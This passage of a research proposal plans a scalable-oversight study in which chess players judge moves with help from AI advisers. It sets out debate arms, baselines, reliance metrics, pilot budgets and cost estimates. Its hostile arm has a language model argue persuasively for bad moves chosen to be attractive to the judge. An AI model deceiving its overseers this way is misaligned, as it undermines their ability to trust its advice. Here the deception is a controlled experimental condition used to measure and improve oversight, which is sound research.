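The worse move has to be one that a person might play. Hebbar and colleagues found such moves with Maia-2, a later version of the program that predicts human moves. They set it to the level of a player rated 2000 and looked for positions where it gave such a player more than a 10% chance of making a mistake. They then paired the engine's best move with the mistake that Maia-2 predicted. An oversight study could do the same with Maia-2 set to each judge's level.

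If every position came from this procedure, judges could learn to distrust whichever move looked natural. The natural move should therefore be the better one in half the positions.

The difference between the moves must also matter. Losing a pawn can turn a level game into a lost one but changes little for a player who is already winning easily. Hebbar and colleagues therefore converted the engine's score into a chance of winning, using a formula from Lichess:

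Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1)

Here c is the score in hundredths of a pawn. A drop from 0 to −100 lowers the chance of winning from 50% to about 41%, while a drop from 600 to 500 lowers it only from about 90% to 86%. Lichess calls a loss of 20 to 30 percentage points a mistake and anything larger a blunder. Hebbar and colleagues left out moves that lost 10 to 20 points when they scored verdicts, because human annotators often disagree with the engine about them. A minimum difference of 20 points would suit an oversight study too.

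Two engines of different design, such as Stockfish and Leela, should agree on the better move after a long search, and the result should not change when the search runs several times longer. In simple endings, a tablebase can replace both engines, and the experimenter can choose pairs of moves in which one wins and the other only draws.

To stop judges from playing the position out, the experimenter can show a board on which the pieces don't move and limit each adviser to quoting four half-moves. Without a limit, advisers would quote far more. According to *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, QUEEN's explanations cover an average of 30 half-moves and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 24. The experimenter should also discard any position in which a search of four half-moves reveals the better move.

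The drawback of the limit is that an honest adviser often won't be able to show the refutation of a bad move and will have to describe it instead. Early trials should compare limits of two, four and eight half-moves. If debate helps only at eight, its benefit probably comes from playing the position out.

### Four arms

Judges answer alone and state their confidence, then see the help their experimental arm provides and answer again. Recording the first answer lets researchers see whether the help changed a judge's mind. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used this sequence to study advice from several AI systems, and also checked that participants had read the advice.

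| Arm | What the judge sees between the two answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | Nothing new, but the same time to think again |
| Move alone | The adviser's recommended move, without reasons |
| One adviser | The same move and 300 words of reasons |
| Debate | The same move, with 300 words divided between the adviser and an opponent who defends the other move |

The move-alone arm separates the value of the recommendation from the value of the argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly included one condition in which the judge saw the proposed answer with no later argument, and another in which the judge also saw a critic's opening statement but no rebuttals.

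In the debate arm, a friendly and a hostile adviser argue in front of the player, as Miller and colleagues suggested. They also considered giving the player several pieces of advice at once, most of them hostile, but two advisers are enough for a first study.

The adviser would recommend the better move in a random 70% of positions, and judges would know this figure. They would learn whether they were right only after the session, so they couldn't use the results to work out which kinds of advice to trust. For the hostile recommendations, a language model would argue for bad moves that Maia-2 predicts the judge will find attractive.

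Judges can't question the advisers in this design. That rules out the kind of cross-examination one reader tried on Willis's advisers, but it lets the researchers check every word of the advice before a judge reads it.

### Three baselines

Two baselines need no extra participants. A judge who always defers to the adviser will be right 70% of the time, and one who never defers will get the same score as on their first answers.

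The hardest baseline to beat is a strategy in which the judge answers when sure and otherwise defers to the adviser. This strategy may explain much of the gain in the first sandwiching study. The experimenter can compute the baseline from the judge's first answers. When the judge and the adviser disagree, the judge's own move is the better choice only if the judge's confidence in it exceeds 70%, because the adviser is right 70% of the time on both easy and hard positions.

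Suppose judges are sure of their answer in 30% of positions and right in 85% of those. If they follow the adviser in the rest, where it is right 70% of the time, their accuracy is 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 74.5%. A debate that brought judges to 73% would beat always deferring to the adviser but would be worse than this rule, which doesn't require judges to read any arguments.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends a more general benchmark: the best result anyone could get by combining the person's own prediction with the AI's recommendation. A judge who sees only the move can reach that benchmark by following the 70% rule, provided judges' confidence is accurate, and any better result has to come from the reasons.

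Judges must state their confidence before they see any advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could consult an AI that gave wrong advice withheld judgment less often. Their average confidence was 46 points higher on a 100-point scale, and their accuracy was about 18 percentage points lower. Confidence measured after the advice would therefore be a poor guide to what judges knew without it.

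### Whether honesty pays

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that researchers should stop ranking oversight methods by the judge's accuracy. It describes a hypothetical method called OpenTrust, in which the adviser picks any answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually pick the right answer when given the choice. In a small test on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score very well, although it involves no oversight.

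They propose measuring how much better an adviser does by arguing for the right answer than by arguing for the wrong one. They call this the agent score difference, or ASD:

ASD = ln(p₁) − ln(p₂)

Here p₁ is the probability that the judge gives the adviser's answer when the adviser argues for the right one, and p₂ is the probability when the adviser argues for the wrong one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. If the judge always defers, both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is 0 and the adviser gains nothing by being honest.

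The measure suits a training method because a model trained to convince the judge will drift towards whichever answers the judge finds convincing. It also doesn't depend on how often the adviser is honest. A chess study can estimate it by showing the same position to two groups of judges, with the adviser defending the better move to one group and the worse move to the other.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge. On their scale, 0 means no advantage for honesty and 2 is the maximum. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. The judge's unaided opinion scored 1.24, and a single argument from one adviser scored 1.23. When the judge could question that adviser, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37.

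The last result suggests that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate, which is another reason to begin with fixed texts. But it comes from one weak model, and people may be better at questioning an adviser. Debate's lead over the unaided judge was also small for a test of 100 problems, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe their experiment as a demonstration.

They acknowledge that the method works only if language models can imitate honest and dishonest advisers reasonably well on request. They also suggest looking at a method's worst scores as well as its average, since a single dangerous recommendation may cause a disaster. In a chess study, the worst of several hundred positions will look bad partly by chance, so the researchers should retest the worst tenth with new judges before drawing conclusions from them.

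### Separating the two kinds of error

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A study needs to report both, because accuracy can rise while over-reliance gets worse.

Suppose judges consider 1,000 recommended moves, of which 700 are good and 300 are bad. Suppose also that giving reasons for a move makes judges more willing to accept it, whether it is good or bad.

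| | Move alone | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 490 of 700 (70%) | 574 of 700 (82%) |
| Bad advice rejected | 150 of 300 (50%) | 105 of 300 (35%) |
| Accuracy | 64.0% | 67.9% |
| D | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| d′ | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Accuracy rises by almost four percentage points when judges see reasons along with the move, which a paper might report as a success for explanations. But the judges now catch 35% of the bad advice instead of 50%, and they would have scored 70% by accepting everything. If half of the advice had been bad, judges who accepted good and bad advice at the same rates as before would have scored higher with the move alone (60%) than with reasons (58.5%).

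The study's main measure would be D, the gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad advice. The last row is a measure from psychology that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applied this approach to advice by counting accepted correct advice as hits and accepted incorrect advice as false alarms. The measure is then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

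where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the matching point on a bell curve. In the example, d′ hardly changes, which shows that the reasons made judges more accepting without making them more discerning.

d′ is infinite when a judge accepts all the good advice or none of the bad, which will happen often if each judge sees only ten recommendations per arm. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, avoided this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With that correction, a judge who accepts all seven good recommendations and none of three bad ones has acceptance rates of 7.5/8 and 0.5/4, and a d′ of about 2.7.

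Acceptance also includes cases where the judge had already chosen the recommended move. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) looks only at cases where the advice conflicts with the person's first answer, and measures how often people switch when the advice is right and how often they keep their answer when it is wrong. The second rate comes closest to measuring resistance to a lie, so a chess study should report it for each arm.

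The program would need to measure judges' calibration separately from their accuracy. Well-calibrated judges are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. A method that leaves accuracy unchanged but makes judges less confident in their wrong answers would still be useful, because an organization could send the doubtful cases to someone else.

### Keeping the comparison fair

The study needs judges of several strengths, such as 36 people in each of three Lichess rating bands (1100 to 1300, 1500 to 1700 and 1900 to 2100). Each judge takes part in all four arms and sees ten positions in each. The positions rotate between arms so no arm gets an easier set. Cui and colleagues rotated their puzzles in the same way.

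Honest and hostile advice should come in random order. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of advice on computer security, gave every participant a sound chatbot for three tasks and a misleading one for the last two. It varied the order of the topics, but the misleading chatbot always came last, so any change in participants' trust could also reflect practice or tiredness.

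Participants in that study learned about the deception afterwards and were only then asked for their full consent. Chess judges can consent in advance, because their task requires them to know that advisers may lie and how likely that is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) is a closer model. Its participants signed a waiver acknowledging that they might be deceived, and learned the correct answers after the conversation.

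#### Checking what the advisers write

Researchers should check the factual claims in each explanation using Hebbar and colleagues' method. If honest advice contains a false claim, they send it back for correction. In hostile advice, they record which claims are false so that they can later see which lies worked.

Strong players still have to read everything. Hebbar and colleagues' four human players agreed with the checking model 83% to 94% of the time when it called a claim wrong, but only 14% to 57% of the time when it called a claim correct, though the sample deliberately contained many doubtful claims. The model could also misread good evidence. It rejected a statement that White "cannot prevent" a knight move because the move was still legal after several White replies, which is what the statement meant.

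Explanations can also seem helpful just because they are there. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), a study of people learning chess tactics, compared useful explanations with placebo explanations and with none. An oversight study should include placebo explanations at least once, such as true statements about the position that have no bearing on the choice.

Another risk is that readers can recognize hostile advice by its style. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more convincingly for positions they already hold, so an adviser assigned the worse move may argue badly. The researchers can test for this by showing readers the texts without the board and asking them to guess which adviser is lying. If the readers do better than chance, the texts need rewriting. Templates would make the two kinds of advice look alike, and QUEEN's developers have already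 generated explanations from templates, using features in an older version of Stockfish. But templated texts may be less persuasive than anything a capable liar would write.

#### Blinding, pay and cheating

The players who check the explanations shouldn't know which move is better until they have finished. One team member should keep the engine's answers, and the others should analyse the results with the study's arms labelled only by letters. That way, the study depends less on the researchers' self-discipline.

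Judges should have a reason to report their real confidence, such as a bonus of 1 − (1 − p)² dollars per position, where p is the probability they assigned to the better move. Someone who is 70% sure expects to earn 79 cents by saying 70% and only 70 cents by saying 100%. But the bonus may not make their judgments more accurate. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, raising the stakes reduced the jump in confidence by about 10 points but had no detectable effect on the loss of accuracy.

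Participants at home could also run Stockfish on a phone. Supervised video sessions would discourage this, and a judge whose supposedly unaided answers are far too good for their rating would be easy to spot.

Before collecting data, the team should publish its main measure, its criteria for excluding judges and its analysis code. Psychologists adopted this practice because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the results can nearly always find one that favours their hypothesis. Before publishing the code, the team should run it on invented data, which often exposes mistakes in the plan.

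### A pilot without deception

The pilot would test whether the explanations are any use, without any lying. The wrong recommendations would come from a search-restricted engine that actually scores the worse move higher, and a language model would explain that engine's reasoning in good faith. Muireall's ladder of engines was a similar idea and also involved no lying.

Half of the recommendations in the pilot are wrong, and judges know this. With this even split, accuracy equals 0.5 + D/2, so judges can't raise it just by accepting more recommendations, good and bad alike.

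Twenty-four judges would each see 40 positions: ten with no help, ten with the move alone, ten with placebo reasons and ten with real reasons. That gives 240 judgments per arm. The comparison between real and placebo reasons would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

The team would give up on the explanations if the measured advantage of real reasons over placebo ones were below about two points, because that result would rule out a ten-point advantage. If the true advantage were ten points, this rule would wrongly reject the explanations in about one pilot in 40. The team could rebuild the explanations and try once more, but a second failure would end the program.

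An advantage of that size is plausible because judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* scored ten points higher after debate than after consultancy.

Language models can test the materials before any person does, which would catch missing text and positions that are far too easy. But asking them to imitate club players may not work, because telling a strong model to play a weak judge may remove knowledge that the real person would have. When Carro and colleagues had Google's Gemma play less knowledgeable people, even the versions that started with accurate beliefs scored only 59% to 66% before the debate, compared with 72% for Gemma without such instructions.

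### The main study

The main study would use 108 judges, hostile advisers and the four arms. Each judge would assess 40 of the 216 positions, for a total of 4,320 judgments, or 1,080 in each arm. By the same reasoning as the earlier sample-size calculation, this is enough to detect a difference of about 12 points in D between two arms. Differences between rating bands would have to be much larger to be detected, because each band supplies only a third of the data.

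Each judge would spend about nine hours, including two of training. At $30 an hour, the judges' pay would total about $29,000, plus about $3,500 in bonuses. Strong players would need about 144 hours to check the 864 texts, at ten minutes each. Rechecking the worst positions would cost about $3,300 more.

Staff salaries would cost far more than paying the judges. At $10,000 a month for each full-time person, a researcher, an engineer and a half-time coordinator would cost $150,000 over six months.

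The program would end here if the results ruled out a ten-point difference in D between any two of the three arms with advice, because there would be no ranking of methods to test elsewhere. That result would still be worth publishing, since it would mean that neither explanations nor debate did much to help judges who lacked only skill. If the results were consistent with both no difference and a ten-point difference, the team could recruit more judges once, up to a number stated in advance.

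### The same protocol in a second subject

Miller and colleagues suggested several other tasks for their advisers. Go would be easy to set up, but they expected to learn more from tasks less like chess. In one, the player designs a cheap bridge that must survive a physics simulation, and a hostile adviser tries to introduce a hidden flaw. They warned that the plans could mislead a real engineer who came across them. Diplomacy, the game used in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, is another possibility, but the best move depends on what the other players decide.

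Mathematical proofs are a better choice. The judge would see two versions of one step in a proof, one true and one false. Lean would check a proof of the true version and a counterexample to the false one. Mathematics students would replace the club players, and the arms, time limits and measures would stay the same.

Before the proof study begins, the team would use the chess results to predict D for each level of judge in each of the three arms with advice. The predictions could take the form Engels and colleagues used, with oversight success as a function of the gap in ability. There are no Elo ratings for reading proofs, so the judges' unaided accuracy would have to stand in for the gap.

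The team would also run the four arms on questions from QuALITY and make a second set of predictions from those results. The program would end unless the chess predictions were closer to the proof results than the QuALITY predictions were, by a margin fixed in advance, such as three points on average. Each measured value of D would be off by about six points by chance alone, so a small advantage for the chess predictions would be weak evidence.

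| Stage | Staff | Time | Judges | Cost | Result that would end the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | One researcher, a half-time engineer | 3 months | 24 club players | About $53,000 | Real reasons fail twice to show a useful advantage over placebo reasons |
| Main study | One researcher, one engineer, a half-time coordinator | 6 months | 108 club players | About $200,000 | No ten-point difference in D between any two arms with advice |
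| Second subject | The same | 8 months | 108 mathematics students, 108 readers | About $290,000 | Chess predicts the proof results no better than QuALITY does |

The whole program would cost about $540,000 and take 17 months, not counting ethics approval. A funder would spend only about a tenth of the money before learning whether the explanations work, or somewhat more if the team had to repeat the pilot.
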